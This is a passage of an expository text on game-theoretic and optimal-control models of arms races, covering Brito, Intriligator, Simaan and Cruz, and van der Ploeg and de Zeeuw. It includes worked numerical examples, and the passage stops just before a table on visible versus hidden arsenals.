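Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, challenged the model's assumptions about when countries attack, what deters them and how a nuclear war would unfold. Mayer built two sets of alternative models. In most of them, an arms race was unlikely to lead to stable peace, and in at least one, mutual deterrence might be impossible. If security means being able to inflict painful retribution, near-complete disarmament is dangerous, as Intriligator and Brito had warned. But Mayer found that mutual cuts to moderate levels would not raise the risk of war and might lower it.

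The disagreement therefore matters most for the cuts that governments are likely to negotiate. In the illustration above, cutting from 1,000 missiles each to 500 leaves both sides safely deterred, but cutting to 150 does not. Whether a treaty is dangerous depends on where the thresholds lie, which in turn depends on uncertain estimates of accuracy, casualties and what a government would tolerate. Mayer urged caution about drawing policy conclusions from models this sensitive to their assumptions.

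In *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model*, a three-page reply in the same issue of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Intriligator and Brito (1986) accepted that different assumptions can change the results dramatically. They wrote that some of Mayer's changes barely affected their conclusions, while others reversed them, producing regions of attack where their own model had deterrence. They still maintained that all of Mayer's results supported their main point. If that point is that an arms race can lead to either war or peace, they were right, but the claim is so broad that few results could contradict it. It doesn't help a government decide whether its own arms race is one of the safe ones, because that requires the details that Mayer showed to be sensitive to the model's assumptions.

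Wolfson (1987), in *A theorem on the existence of zones of initiation and deterrence*, examined when the safe region exists. In one case with two countries, it disappears and the region of initiation fills the middle of the diagram. The conditions that guarantee a safe region become less plausible as the number of countries grows. Wolfson showed that counterexamples are easy to construct when missiles are effective enough against other missiles and enough countries take part, but did not prove that deterrence among many countries is impossible.

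Under the linear formula, if every country wants 200 missiles to survive a joint strike by all the others and f = 0.4, two countries need about 330 missiles each and three need 1,000 each. With four, the requirement rises faster than the arsenals, so no finite number is enough. Kugler and Zagare report that Intriligator and Brito, by contrast, had expected the probability of war to fall towards zero as more countries acquired large arsenals. In this example, that could happen only if the countries protected their missiles better or did not expect their rivals to attack together.

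## What happens when weapons accumulate and each state plans ahead?

A missile lasts for many years, so a government that builds one gives up consumption now in return for security later. The static model left this out by treating arms as if a state rented them. In 1972, the economist Dagobert Brito published *A Dynamic Model of an Armaments Race*, in which each state plans its whole future build-up. Brito and Intriligator restated the model in 1974 and took its index of defence from the missile war.

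Each state has a fixed national product N a year and divides it between consumption C and new weapons u. A share δ of its stock wears out each year, so

C + u = N

dx/dt = u − δx

The state chooses its path of consumption and building to maximize its utility over all future time, with later years discounted at the rate r:

∫ e^(−rt) U(C, D(x, y)) dt

### The shadow price of a weapon

It looks as though the state has to choose infinitely many numbers at once, one for every future moment. Control theory simplifies the task by giving each weapon a *shadow price*, μ, which is the total utility that one more weapon would bring the state from now on. The state can then make its choice one moment at a time, using the *Hamiltonian*. This is the sum of the utility it enjoys now and the value of the weapons it is adding to its stock:

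H = U(C, D(x, y)) + μ(u − δx)

Moving one unit of output from consumption to weapons costs ∂U/∂C and gains μ. A state that is building weapons keeps moving output until the two are equal:

μ = ∂U/∂C

If a weapon is worth less than the consumption given up to build it, the state builds nothing and lets its arsenal wear out. The state can therefore arm quickly but disarm no faster than its weapons wear out.

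The shadow price also has to make weapons worth holding. Over a year, a state that discounts at the rate r needs a return of rμ on each weapon. The weapon provides security, loses δμ through wear and may change in value:

rμ = (∂U/∂D)(∂D/∂x) − δμ + dμ/dt

When the stock and its price stop changing, dμ/dt is zero. Replacing μ with ∂U/∂C gives the condition for a resting point:

**(r + δ)(∂U/∂C) = (∂U/∂D)(∂D/∂x)**

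The right side is the security value of one more weapon for a year, and the left side is the yearly cost of owning it, in units of utility. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1987), in *Perfect equilibrium in a model of competitive arms accumulation*, call this cost the user cost of weapons and split it into a rental charge and a depreciation charge. Brito and Intriligator also require the discounted value of the arsenal to shrink towards zero in the distant future, which rules out plans that pile up valuable weapons for ever.

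Once its stock of weapons stops changing, the state builds just enough to replace what wears out, so C = N − δx. Depreciation is the only part of the user cost that uses up output. The other part, r, reflects the state's impatience.

An illustration shows what the condition implies. Let utility be ln C + 0.5(ln x − ln y), income 100, δ = 0.1 and r = 0.05. One more unit of consumption is then worth 1/C, and one more weapon is worth 0.5/x a year, so the condition becomes

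0.15/(100 − 0.1x) = 0.5/x.

The solution is x = 250. Replacing worn-out weapons takes 25 units of output a year and leaves 75 for consumption. As a check, one more weapon at this point adds 0.002 units of utility in its first year. Discounting and wear reduce that gain by 15 per cent a year, so the weapon's total value is 0.002/0.15, or about 0.0133. One more unit of consumption is worth the same to a state that consumes 75.

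The same state would hold only 222 weapons if it had to rent them at 0.15 a year, because it would be paying the interest charge out of its income. Patience has a larger effect. The general solution for this utility function is x = 0.5N/(r + 1.5δ), which gives 333 weapons for a state that barely discounts the future and 167 for one that discounts it at 15 per cent. In this model a short-sighted government holds fewer weapons because most of their benefit comes later, even though people often blame such governments for arms races.

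Planning ahead also determines the speed of adjustment, which was an assumption in the static model. In the illustration, a state near its resting point of 250 weapons closes any gap at about 22 per cent a year. With 240 weapons, it builds about 26 a year, of which 24 replace old ones. It adjusts gradually because one sharp cut in consumption lowers utility more than a series of small ones. If utility rose in a straight line with consumption, the state would have no reason to spread out the cuts and would build as fast as it could until it reached its target.

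### Fear without reaction

The condition that produced 250 does not include the rival's stock, y, so the state wants the same arsenal however many weapons the rival holds. In Richardson's form, its arming near the resting point is roughly dx/dt = 55 − 0.22x, with a large grievance term and a defence coefficient of zero.

If the rival doubles its arsenal, this state's utility falls by as much as if it had lost 29 per cent of its consumption. But the loss is the same however many weapons the state owns, so the rival's buildup does not make another weapon more useful or change the state's best choice.

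A state reacts to its rival's arms only if those arms change the balance between the two sides of the resting condition. Differentiating that condition with respect to y, as Brito and Intriligator do, shows three ways this can happen.

| What the rival's extra weapon changes | Term | Effect on the state's own arming |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity: security is lower, so more of it is worth more | (∂²U/∂D²)(∂D/∂x)(∂D/∂y) | Raises it |
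| Dilution or reinforcement: one more weapon adds less security, or more | (∂U/∂D)(∂²D/∂x∂y) | Lowers or raises it |
| Consumption: goods are worth less, or more, to an insecure state | −(r + δ)(∂²U/∂C∂D)(∂D/∂y) | Raises or lowers it |

The sum of the three terms gives the direction of the reaction. The size of the reaction is that sum divided by how quickly the net benefit of another weapon falls as the state's own stock grows.

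If the index of defence D in the illustration is the ratio x/y, utility is ln C + 0.5 ln D. Scarcity contributes 0.5/(xy), and dilution contributes −0.5/(xy) because each of the state's weapons counts for less against a larger rival. These two terms cancel, and the consumption term is zero because utility from consumption and utility from security are added together. A state can therefore judge its security only by the ratio of forces and still not respond to its rival, unlike the earlier state with a ratio goal.

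A small change in preferences produces a reaction. Replace the security term with −0.5y/x, which still depends only on the ratio but falls more steeply when the state is outnumbered. Scarcity is now twice as strong as dilution, and one more weapon is worth 0.5y/x² a year, which rises with y. With the same income, depreciation and discount rate, the state wants these stocks:

| Rival's stock | Security term 0.5(ln x − ln y) | Security term −0.5y/x |
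|---|---|---|
| 125 | 250 | 184 |
| 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 500 | 250 | 333 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 434 |

When the rival holds 250, an observer cannot tell the two kinds of state apart without seeing the rival's stock change.

If the index of defence instead depends on the state's share of all weapons, x/(x + y), a rival's arming makes an extra weapon more valuable to a state that is ahead, which responds by arming, and less valuable to one that is behind, which cuts back. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw find another case in which neither state reacts to the other's weapons. If security rises linearly with a state's lead over its rival, the defence coefficient is zero. Both states still arm, because each wants a lead.

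Brito and Intriligator rule out dilution at high levels of arms by assuming that the rival's effect on the usefulness of a state's own weapons fades to nothing as arsenals grow. They show that the index from their missile war has this property. They conclude that, above some level, each state responds to more rival weapons by acquiring more of its own. This conclusion seems to need a further assumption, because in the ratio example dilution fades as the rival's arsenal grows, but scarcity fades at the same rate and the reaction never appears.

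The consumption term also affects the wider economy. Brito's states have a fixed income, whereas *A dynamic model of capital and arms accumulation* lets a state invest in productive capital as well as weapons. If consumption and weapons contribute separately to utility, an unexpected rise in the present threat reduces investment because the state diverts output to arms. A threat that the state foresees raises investment at first, presumably because a richer economy can better afford weapons when they are needed. If the value of consumption depends on the weapons stock, a present threat may not reduce investment even in the short run. In the long run, military conflict does not change capital accumulation under either kind of utility.

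### Why the two plans can fit together

So far the rival's stock has been taken as given. An equilibrium requires a pair of stocks, each the best long-run reply to the other. Brito and Intriligator prove in two steps that such a pair exists.

The first step puts an upper limit on each arsenal. A state that spent its whole income on weapons would add N units a year and lose δx to wear, so its stock would rise until δx = N, or x = N/δ, which is 1,000 weapons in the illustration. Because the first units of consumption are infinitely valuable in the model, a state always consumes something, and its resting stock is below N/δ whatever the rival holds. With the security term −0.5y/x, the desired stock approaches 1,000 as the rival's arsenal grows but never reaches it.

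The second step uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The pairs of arms stocks between some low level and each state's ceiling form a rectangle. Each pair leads to a new pair, made up of each state's best reply to the other's stock. These replies vary continuously and stay inside the rectangle, so by Brouwer's theorem at least one pair leads back to itself. At that pair, neither state wants to change its long-run stock.

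For two identical states, we can see why without the theorem. If its rival has one weapon, a state with the security term −0.5y/x wants more, 18. If the rival has 1,000, the state wants fewer, 434. Somewhere in between, the state must want exactly as many as its rival has, and here that number is 250.

The theorem does not show how many equilibria exist or how many weapons each state holds at them. Total disarmament is also an equilibrium in this example, since a state with an unarmed rival needs no weapons, but it is fragile because a single weapon on one side would make the other want 18. Two states with high incomes and durable weapons could also settle at an enormous level of arms, as long as it was below the ceiling.

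### Myopic and extrapolating states

Whether the states reach an equilibrium depends on what each expects the other to do. Brito and Intriligator prove that the equilibrium is stable if the states are myopic, meaning that each expects its rival's stock to stay the same. When a state has fewer weapons than it wants in the long run, the shadow price of weapons is high, so it consumes less and its arsenal grows. When it has too many, the shadow price is low and the arsenal shrinks. Each state therefore always moves towards its own reaction curve, and Brito and Intriligator infer the equilibrium's stability from a diagram of the two curves.

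That last step requires the product of the curves' slopes where they cross to be below one, as in Richardson's model. With the security term −0.5y/x, the slope at 250 is 0.43 for both states, so any small disturbance dies out. But if two rising curves cross three times between the floor and the ceiling, the middle crossing is a tipping point, and even myopic states move away from it. The proposition therefore holds when there is only one equilibrium but needs qualifying when there are several.

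Stability is in doubt if states predict a rival's future stock from both its present level and how fast it is changing, a case that Brito's 1972 model also considered. Each state's response to a trend then strengthens the trend. Predicting this way still seems sensible, because weapons take years to build and a state that responds only to the present level falls behind throughout a build-up.

In the earlier example with p = 1.5, each of the two states has a best reply of 0.75y + 5 to an expected rival stock of y, and the resting point is 20. Here, both states start with no arms and move to their best stock in every round. The columns differ only in how each state forecasts the other's stock.

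| Round | Present stock will last | Last change will repeat once | Last change will repeat twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 12.5 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 13.7 | 25.6 | 57.3 |
| 6 | 16.4 | 28.4 | 105.3 |
| 8 | 18.0 | 23.2 | 112.1 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 17.6 | 18.0 |

Myopic states approach the equilibrium stock of 20 from below. States that extrapolate one round ahead overshoot to 28, then move around 20 in shrinking swings. States that look two rounds ahead build more than five times the equilibrium stock, then see the build-up slow, expect it to reverse and scrap their arms. Their swings grow over time, although the equilibrium has not moved. In general, if both states adjust fully in each round, the swings grow when the slope of the reaction curve times the number of rounds they look ahead exceeds one. States that adjust more slowly can look further ahead before their swings start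 to grow.

The illustration exaggerates the collapse, because states in Brito's model can disarm only by letting weapons wear out. That limit would not remove the cause of the overshoot, which is mistaken forecasts. In the eighth round, each far-looking state prepares for a rival with 143 units in the next round, but the rival then has only 80. Myopic states also forecast wrongly, because each expects the other to stop arming and is wrong every round until their arsenals stop changing.

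A state that planned well would predict its rival's actions by working out the rival's own plan. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw describe Brito's model as a differential game in which both states do this, but commit to their plans at the start and cannot respond to the weapons stocks they later observe.

### One planner facing a Richardson rival

Another way to handle expectations is to assume that a state knows exactly how its rival will react. *An Optimal Control Model of Arms Races* (Gillespie, Zinnes and colleagues, 1977), published in the *American Political Science Review*, gives this knowledge to one side only. The rival still follows Richardson's equation, while the other country plans its own arms spending.

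The planner's goal is an "arms balance", an idea taken from the traditional literature on the balance of power, in which states try to prevent others from becoming strong enough to dominate them. Consumption does not enter the goal as it does in Brito's model. The problem is a *linear-quadratic regulator*, the type engineers use to hold a machine near a desired setting. The system follows linear equations, and the penalty for any deviation grows with its square. The solution is a rule that adjusts the planner's spending to what the rival does.

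Knowing the rival's equation changes a planner's best choice. Suppose a state wants ten more weapons than its rival, gives equal weight to the burden of arms and any shortfall, and faces a rival that eventually acquires half a weapon for each one the state holds. A myopic state ends up with 6.7 weapons against the rival's 3.3. A planner that anticipates the rival's response and does not discount the future stops at 4 against the rival's 2, and its total loss is 40 instead of 44. It accepts a larger shortfall because each weapon it buys narrows the gap by only half a weapon. If the rival acquired more than one weapon for each one the state held, buying weapons would widen the gap, and the planner would do best to have none.

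Gillespie and colleagues assumed that a planner free to choose any level of spending can bring the rival's arms to any level within a finite time. Their model omits the budget ceiling that is so important in Brito's.

They estimated the model for six planners in three races, using spending figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The figures covered 1947–72 for the two superpowers and 1950–72 for the others. For each planner, they asked whether the policy led to an equilibrium, meaning a point where the rival's arms stop changing, and whether that equilibrium was stable.

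| Race | Planner | Equilibrium and stability |
|---|---|---|
| Superpowers | United States | No |
| Superpowers | Soviet Union | No |
| Alliances | NATO | Yes |
| Alliances | Warsaw Pact | Yes |
| Middle East | Israel | Yes |
| Middle East | Egypt, Syria and Jordan | No |

The contrast between the superpowers and their alliances is hard to interpret. The United States and the Soviet Union accounted for most of their alliances' military spending, so the two pairs of series describe much the same race. Allies' spending may have steadied the totals. But the superpower data also start three years earlier, and the researchers subtracted a fixed amount from all Soviet figures after a change in Soviet accounting around 1960. Gillespie and colleagues urged caution about the results, given how well the model fitted. With at most 26 yearly observations, the labels "stable" and "unstable" are tentative.

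The same approach works with other goals. In *Deterrence and arms races*, Gillespie, Zinnes and colleagues had the planner aim to meet the deterrence requirement from the missile war, and they again estimated the model from defence spending.

In both studies, though, only one side plans. When the United States plans, the Soviet Union mechanically follows Richardson's equation, and when the Soviet Union plans, the United States follows it. The two sets of estimates cannot both correctly describe how the countries behave, because a country that was optimizing against its rival would not follow the fixed equation that the rival's plan relies on.

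## How did Simaan and Cruz turn the arms race into a differential game?

If both countries plan, neither can treat the other's behavior as a fixed equation. The best American plan depends on the rule the Soviet Union follows, and that rule is the best Soviet plan only if the United States does what the Soviet Union expects. A *differential game* models both plans together, as a game in continuous time in which the players' choices change shared quantities, here the two weapon stocks. In 1975, M. Simaan and J. B. Cruz of the University of Illinois used such a game to derive Richardson's equations for two states that both plan.

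### Two planners instead of one

The first differential games, which Rufus Isaacs began to study in the 1950s, mostly concerned pursuit and evasion. They were zero-sum, so one side's gain was exactly the other's loss. Starr (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, dropped this assumption because it rules out mutual interest. Modeling an arms race requires the more general theory, since both states pay for their weapons and both could gain by building fewer.

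A second planner changes the value of a weapon. In Brito's model, the yearly return on a weapon came from the security it provided, less wear, plus any change in its shadow price μ. Now suppose that the rival's building v depends on the stocks it sees. Let ν be the shadow price that the first state puts on one more rival weapon, which is normally negative. The condition becomes

rμ = (∂U/∂D)(∂D/∂x) − δμ + dμ/dt + ν(∂v/∂x).

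The last term is new. If the rival builds more when x rises, the term is negative, and a weapon is worth less because it provokes a reply. Starr derived the general form of this term and showed that it disappears when there is only one planner or when the rival's plan ignores the stocks. The term also makes the problem much harder to solve, because each state's rule depends on the other's and the two have to be found together.

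### Schedules and rules

Suppose two governments are planning ten years of shipbuilding. Each could pass a law that fixes the number of ships to build each year and can't be amended. If each law is the best reply to the other, the pair is an *open-loop equilibrium*. Alternatively, each could adopt a formula that sets the year's building from the current size of both fleets. If each formula is the best reply to the other from any pair of fleets, the pair is a *feedback equilibrium*. *Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic N-player differential games* (Cohen and Jian, 2026) distinguishes the two by what happens when one player departs from its plan. In an open-loop game the others carry on as before, while in a feedback game they react as soon as the departure changes the state of the game.

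Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, adds an intermediate case in which the players see the stocks only at set dates, much as a government might rely on a yearly intelligence estimate. An open-loop plan is the extreme case, in which the players see the stocks only once, at the start.

As long as events go as expected, the rest of each shipbuilding law is still the best reply to the other. If a storm sinks a quarter of one fleet, the laws are no longer best replies, and both governments would like to repeal them. A feedback rule, by contrast, already specifies how much to build after such a loss. Cruz points out that a player who recalculates its feedback strategy partway through the game arrives at the same strategy, so it has no reason to abandon it. This makes the rule credible, provided that each side can see the other's weapons.

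Observation also creates a difficulty, because states that can see stocks can also remember them. A state could announce that it will respond to any unexpected rival weapon with an enormous build-up. If the rival believes this, it doesn't build the weapon, and the state never has to carry out its threat. *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory* (Başar, 2026) gives a two-stage example with uncountably many equilibria of this sort. One player's rule contains an extra term that is zero as long as the other behaves as predicted. By making the term large enough, that player can push its own loss towards zero and leave the other to do all the work.

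Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw exclude such threats by requiring the rules to be an equilibrium from every possible pair of stocks, including pairs that should never occur. Başar selects the same equilibrium by adding small random shocks to the stocks. Unexpected stocks then occur constantly, so a state would have to keep carrying out its threats, and the only remaining equilibrium depends on current stocks alone. Random shocks seem a reasonable assumption, since real arsenals are subject to accidents and delays. But the choice of equilibrium is still an added assumption, and the link with Richardson depends on it.

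### The two papers of 1975

Simaan and Cruz published their continuous-time version, *Formulation of Richardson's Model of Arms Race from a Differential Game Viewpoint*, in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 1975. As Cruz summarizes it, the state variables are the two nations' arms levels, and each nation controls its own arms spending. Each nation's cost function is quadratic in arms levels, spending and consumption. The solution is a feedback Nash equilibrium in which each nation's spending is a linear function of the arms levels, so the arms levels follow a pair of linear differential equations like Richardson's.

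In the second paper, *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control*, published in *Management Science*, Simaan and Cruz (1975) divided the race into separate stages. They again found that quadratic costs and feedback strategies give the race Richardson's structure. They also gave a procedure for calculating the strategies from a set of recursive equations, and suggested using it to predict Richardson's coefficients. Someone who knew each side's goals and the cost of its arms could then work out k, a and g without first observing the race.

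Richardson's form does not by itself show that states are reacting to each other. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw found that the stocks in an open-loop equilibrium also follow equations of this form, even though both sides committed to their spending at the start, so they think the coefficients should not be read as reactions in that case. The coefficients also usually differ from those in a feedback equilibrium. Sun and Yong (2018) show in *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Two-Person Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* that an open-loop equilibrium, rewritten as a rule that depends on the current state, is generally not the feedback equilibrium.

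### One year of the race

A single stage is enough to show where the coefficients come from. The following game is an illustration, simpler than the games in either paper. A tenth of each arsenal wears out every year, so the first state's next stock is x′ = 0.9x + u and the second's is y′ = 0.9y + v. Each state wants to end the year m weapons ahead. The first chooses u to minimize

u²/2 + (w/2)(x′ − y′ − m)²,

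where w is the weight on security relative to the cost of building. The second state has the same cost with the roles reversed. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

u = w(m + y′ − x′) and v = w(m + x′ − y′).

Each state's building depends on next year's stocks, which include what the other is building now. Subtracting the second equation from the first and using the laws of motion gives next year's gap, x′ − y′ = 0.9(x − y)/(1 + 2w). Putting this back into the first equation gives the equilibrium rule:

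**u = wm + [0.9w/(1 + 2w)](y − x)**

With w = 0.5 and m = 10, the rule is u = 5 + 0.225(y − x). After wear, the first state's stock changes over the year by

x′ − x = 0.225y − 0.325x + 5,

which is Richardson's equation with yearly steps.

A state that expected its rival to build nothing would instead follow u = 3.3 + 0.3(y − x). Expecting the rival to arm raises the constant to 5 and lowers the coefficient on the gap to 0.225. The coefficient falls because whichever side is ahead builds less, which closes part of the gap without any effort by the side that is behind.

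Halving the weight on security changes all three coefficients, each by a different proportion.

| | w = 0.5 | w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence coefficient, k | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| Fatigue coefficient, a | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| Grievance term, g | 5 | 2.5 |
| Each side's resting stock | 50 | 25 |

The grievance term halves and the defence coefficient falls by a third. The fatigue coefficient falls by less than a quarter, because 0.1 of it is wear, which doesn't depend on preferences. In Richardson's equations these would look like three separate changes in the public mood.

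The speed of adjustment comes from the cost of building. That cost grows with the square of u, so a build-up is cheaper when spread over several years.

In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's continuous-time game, the coefficients have similar meanings. The grievance term comes from the desired lead, the defence coefficient comes from how quickly extra security loses value, and the fatigue coefficient is the defence coefficient plus depreciation. They describe fatigue as the economic burden of a state's own weapons, but in both their formula and the one above, a larger arsenal seems to slow further arming because more of it wears out and because the state is closer to the lead it wants.

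The one-year game shows why a rule is useful after a surprise. Suppose that both states hold 50 weapons and have each ordered 5 for the coming year when an explosion destroys 20 of the first state's weapons. The first state would want to raise its order to 11 if the second kept to its order, and the second would want to build nothing if the first kept to its order. Under the rule, the first builds 9.5 and the second 0.5, and each of these is the best reply to the other.

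It also shows why the coefficients do not belong to one state alone. Simaan and Cruz suggested that their method could help to assess the aid a large nation gives to smaller ones in an arms race. Suppose that an ally pays half the first state's building costs, which has the same effect as doubling its w to 1. The two rules become

u = 8 + 0.36(y − x) and v = 6 + 0.18(x − y).

The second state receives no aid and wants the same lead as before, yet its grievance term rises from 5 to 6 and its defence coefficient falls from 0.225 to 0.18. The race settles at about 69 weapons for the first state and 66 for the second, instead of 50 each. An adviser who estimated the second state's old rule and assumed that it would continue would predict about 64 and 60, which is a lead of more than four weapons instead of three.

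The game also restricts the coefficients. For any w and m, k must be below 0.45, and a must exceed k by exactly the rate of wear. Richardson put k about 0.73 a year above a for 1909–13, which no choice of w and m can produce. Either the alliances wanted something other than a fixed lead, or this kind of cost function is wrong for them. The conflict would not appear in Richardson's equations alone, because they allow any positive coefficients, although estimating those coefficients from data is also difficult.

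### Working backwards

Over several years, a state must consider how today's weapons will affect later choices. *Backward induction* starts with the final year, when there is no later choice to consider, and the one-year rule above applies. If both states follow it, the first state's cost in the final year depends only on its lead d = x − y at the start of that year. With w = 0.5 and m = 10, the cost is

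37.5 − 3.375d + 0.076d².

In the year before the final one, the state minimizes the sum of this cost and its cost for the current year. From equal stocks, each weapon it adds leaves 0.9 of a weapon for the final year but leads the rival to build 0.225 more, so the final year's lead improves by only 0.675. Each unit of missing lead adds 5 to the cost at the margin, so this improvement lowers the cost by 3.375. The state therefore builds 5 + 3.375, or about 8.4 weapons, compared with 9.5 if both sides had committed to schedules. The extra term in the shadow-price condition accounts for the difference.

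The same calculation works for any number of years, because a quadratic cost next year always produces a linear rule and another quadratic cost this year. Only the numbers in the quadratic change. Let q be the coefficient on d²/2. Its value with one more year to go is

q(new) = 0.81s(1 + s)/(1 + 2s)², where s = w + q(old).

This is a small example of a *Riccati equation*, which control engineers use to calculate how strongly to correct a deviation. Working backward from zero after the last year, q goes to 0.152, 0.164 and 0.165 and then barely changes. The defence coefficient is 0.9s/(1 + 2s), so it settles just as quickly. In this illustration the states do not discount the future.

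| Years left | Defence, k | Fatigue, a | Grievance, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.325 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.255 | 0.355 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 0.257 | 0.357 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 0.257 | 0.357 | 12.5 |
| No end | 0.257 | 0.357 | 14.0 |

Richardson's constant coefficients therefore suit an arms race with no known end date. If the end date is known, the coefficients change as it approaches, with the largest change in the grievance term.

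Because weapons last, foresight almost triples that term, although neither state has become more hostile. The resting stock rises from 50 weapons each to 140, and the yearly cost to each side from 37.5 to 123, but neither gains the lead it wants. Bar-El, Kagan and Tishler (2009), in *Short-term versus long-term military planning*, found the same result in a model of Israel and Syria based on actual budgets and weapon prices. When both countries planned for the whole horizon instead of one five-year period at a time, Israel's discounted utility fell from 37.5 to 31.1 and Syria's from 10.3 to 7.9. Yet each country did better by planning for the whole horizon, whatever the other did.

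One equation for q is enough when the two states are identical. Otherwise each state has its own Riccati equation containing the other's coefficients, so the two equations have to be solved together. Starr called these *generalized Riccati equations* because they reduce to the version engineers use when there is one player. In continuous time they are differential equations, and for a race with no end date they become algebraic equations, which can have several solutions. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw report three solutions in their model and keep the only one that gives the value functions the right curvature.

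### What the quadratic form leaves out

Starr thought linear-quadratic games were probably the only interesting class of differential games that could easily be solved exactly, and this convenience explains much of their appeal. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw replace their utility function with a quadratic approximation to get an explicit solution. Such an approximation is close only near the point around which it is taken, and can be very inaccurate far from it.

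The one-year rule has no budget constraint, so a state that is 400 weapons behind builds 95 in a year whether or not its economy can produce them. The quadratic cost stays finite however little is left to consume, unlike the value of consumption in Brito's model. The rule also allows negative building. A state more than 22 weapons ahead would pay to scrap some, because the cost function penalizes too large a lead as heavily as too small a one. If states can disarm only by letting weapons wear out, both the rule and Richardson's equation stop being linear where building would turn negative.

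Under a linear rule, a state responds to the hundredth rival weapon exactly as it does to the first. Such a rule can't describe a small state that gives up when it is hopelessly outnumbered, or a deterrence threshold below which extra missiles achieve little. Uncertainty about the future also never leads a state to build a reserve, because in a linear-quadratic game random shocks that average zero leave the rule unchanged, however large they are. The equilibrium also requires each government to know its rival's arsenal, costs and goals.

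If an arms race has no final year, even the linearity of the rule is partly an assumption. Backward induction produces a linear rule when there is a final year to start from. Otherwise, modelers usually guess that the future cost is quadratic and check that the guess fits, which does not rule out other solutions. In *軍縮の微分ゲームモデル* ("A Differential Game Model of Disarmament"), Yamaguchi analyzed a game between two states that both dislike the total stock of weapons. He did not make this guess, and he found many more equilibria, with rules that also depend only on the current stock but are not linear. Some have smaller arsenals than the linear equilibrium, and if the two states are alike and very patient, the stock can come close to what they would choose by cooperating. The model does not determine which of these equilibria the states would play.

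## Does it matter whether each side can observe the other's weapons?

A government that cannot see its rival's arsenal can still plan against it, but it cannot respond if the rival builds more than expected. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw compared races with and without monitoring in a model they circulated as a memorandum in 1987 and published in 1990. In their open-loop equilibrium, neither country can monitor the other's weapons. In their feedback equilibrium, both can, and they found that both countries then hold fewer weapons.

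### Guns, butter and the lead in weapons

The model has two countries, West and East. In the West, households choose how much to work and consume, firms employ them, and the government funds weapons with a lump-sum tax, which does not depend on what a household earns. In the East, a planner makes all these choices. There is no trade, borrowing or private investment, so building weapons requires people to consume less and work more. The tax does not distort anyone's choices, and the two countries have the same technology and preferences, so the Western government and the Eastern planner face the same trade-off. The difference between markets and central planning therefore has no effect on the arms race.

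Security depends only on the lead, x − y. If both sides add ten weapons, neither is any safer. In a simplified form of van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's quadratic approximation, the first state's payoff at each moment is

−(c/2)u² + s(x − y) − (w/2)(x − y)².

Here c measures the burden of building, s is the security that one more weapon brings when the two sides are equally armed, and w is how quickly that benefit falls as the lead grows. Each state wants a lead of s/w, but they cannot both have it. Unless otherwise noted, the illustrative numerical examples below use r = 0.05, δ = 0.1, c = 1, s = 0.3 and w = 0.02, so each state wants to be 15 weapons ahead.

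### Three solutions

Suppose first that the two states cooperate and maximize the sum of their payoffs. One side's lead is the other's deficit, so the terms in s cancel. If the states start with equal stocks, weapons bring them no joint benefit, so they do best to stop building and let their arsenals wear out. Two arsenals of 20 weapons would shrink to fewer than three each in 20 years. But van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw point out that this outcome would not last without enforcement, because each state gains by cheating. In the example, a state that expected its rival never to build again would start building 1.4 weapons a year.

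In the open-loop equilibrium, each state takes the other's building schedule as fixed. It builds until the cost of one more weapon, cu, equals the weapon's shadow price μ. At rest the two stocks are equal, and the shadow-price condition from Brito's model becomes rμ = s − δμ. Each state therefore builds

**u = s/[c(r + δ)]**

a year, which is 2 weapons in the example. Dividing by the rate of wear gives a stock of 20 on each side.

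For the feedback equilibrium, write d for the lead x − y, and let V(d) be the total discounted payoff that a state can expect when its lead is d. This value must satisfy

rV = −(c/2)u² + sd − (w/2)d² + V′(d)(u − v − δd).

The last term is the value of the change in the lead, which depends on what both sides build and on wear. The first state sets cu = V′(d). Now try a linear rule, u = g + q(y − x), with the matching rule v = g + q(x − y) for the rival. Substituting both rules and collecting the terms in d² gives

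3q² + (r + 2δ)q − w/c = 0,

and the positive solution is

q = [−(r + 2δ) + √((r + 2δ)² + 12w/c)]/6.

Collecting the terms in d gives the constant, which is also what each state builds when stocks are equal:

**g = s/[c(r + δ + q)].**

In the example, q is 0.05 and g is 1.5, so the rule is u = 1.5 + 0.05(y − x). In Richardson's terms, the defence coefficient is 0.05, the fatigue coefficient is 0.15 and the grievance term is 1.5.

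| | Neither side can observe | Both sides can observe | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons each side builds a year | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Each side's resting stock | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Each side's total discounted loss | 40 | 22.5 | 0 |

The losses apply to any race that starts with equal stocks, since both sides then build at a constant rate from the first day. Observation also helps both sides if one starts ahead. With an initial lead of 20 weapons, observation is worth about 16 to the leader and 19 to the state behind.

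If one side starts ahead in the open-loop race, the stocks again move as though the two sides were reacting to each other. Both sides appear to follow the rule u = 2 + 0.055(y − x), which is a slightly stronger reaction than the real one in the feedback race.

### The advantage of being seen

The formulas for building differ only by the q in the denominator. When the rival can see a new weapon, it responds by building 0.05 more a year for each weapon of lead, so the lead disappears faster. For the state deciding whether to build, this has the same effect as weapons wearing out at 15 per cent a year instead of 10. The weapon's shadow price falls from 2 to 1.5, and the state builds less. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw explain their result the same way.

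In this model, states show restraint because they know their rivals will see what they build. Observation does not correct any mistakes, because even in the open-loop equilibrium each state correctly predicts how many weapons the other will have. In McGuire's work on secrecy, by contrast, states had to allow for error in their counts. Some models of AI racing study a similar uncertainty about hidden capabilities.

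Suppose the first state can see the second's weapons but keeps its own hidden. The first then settles at 17.6 weapons and the second at 15.7. The second arms less because it expects the first to respond to whatever it builds. If the two start with equal stocks, their total losses depend on whose weapons are visible, as follows.

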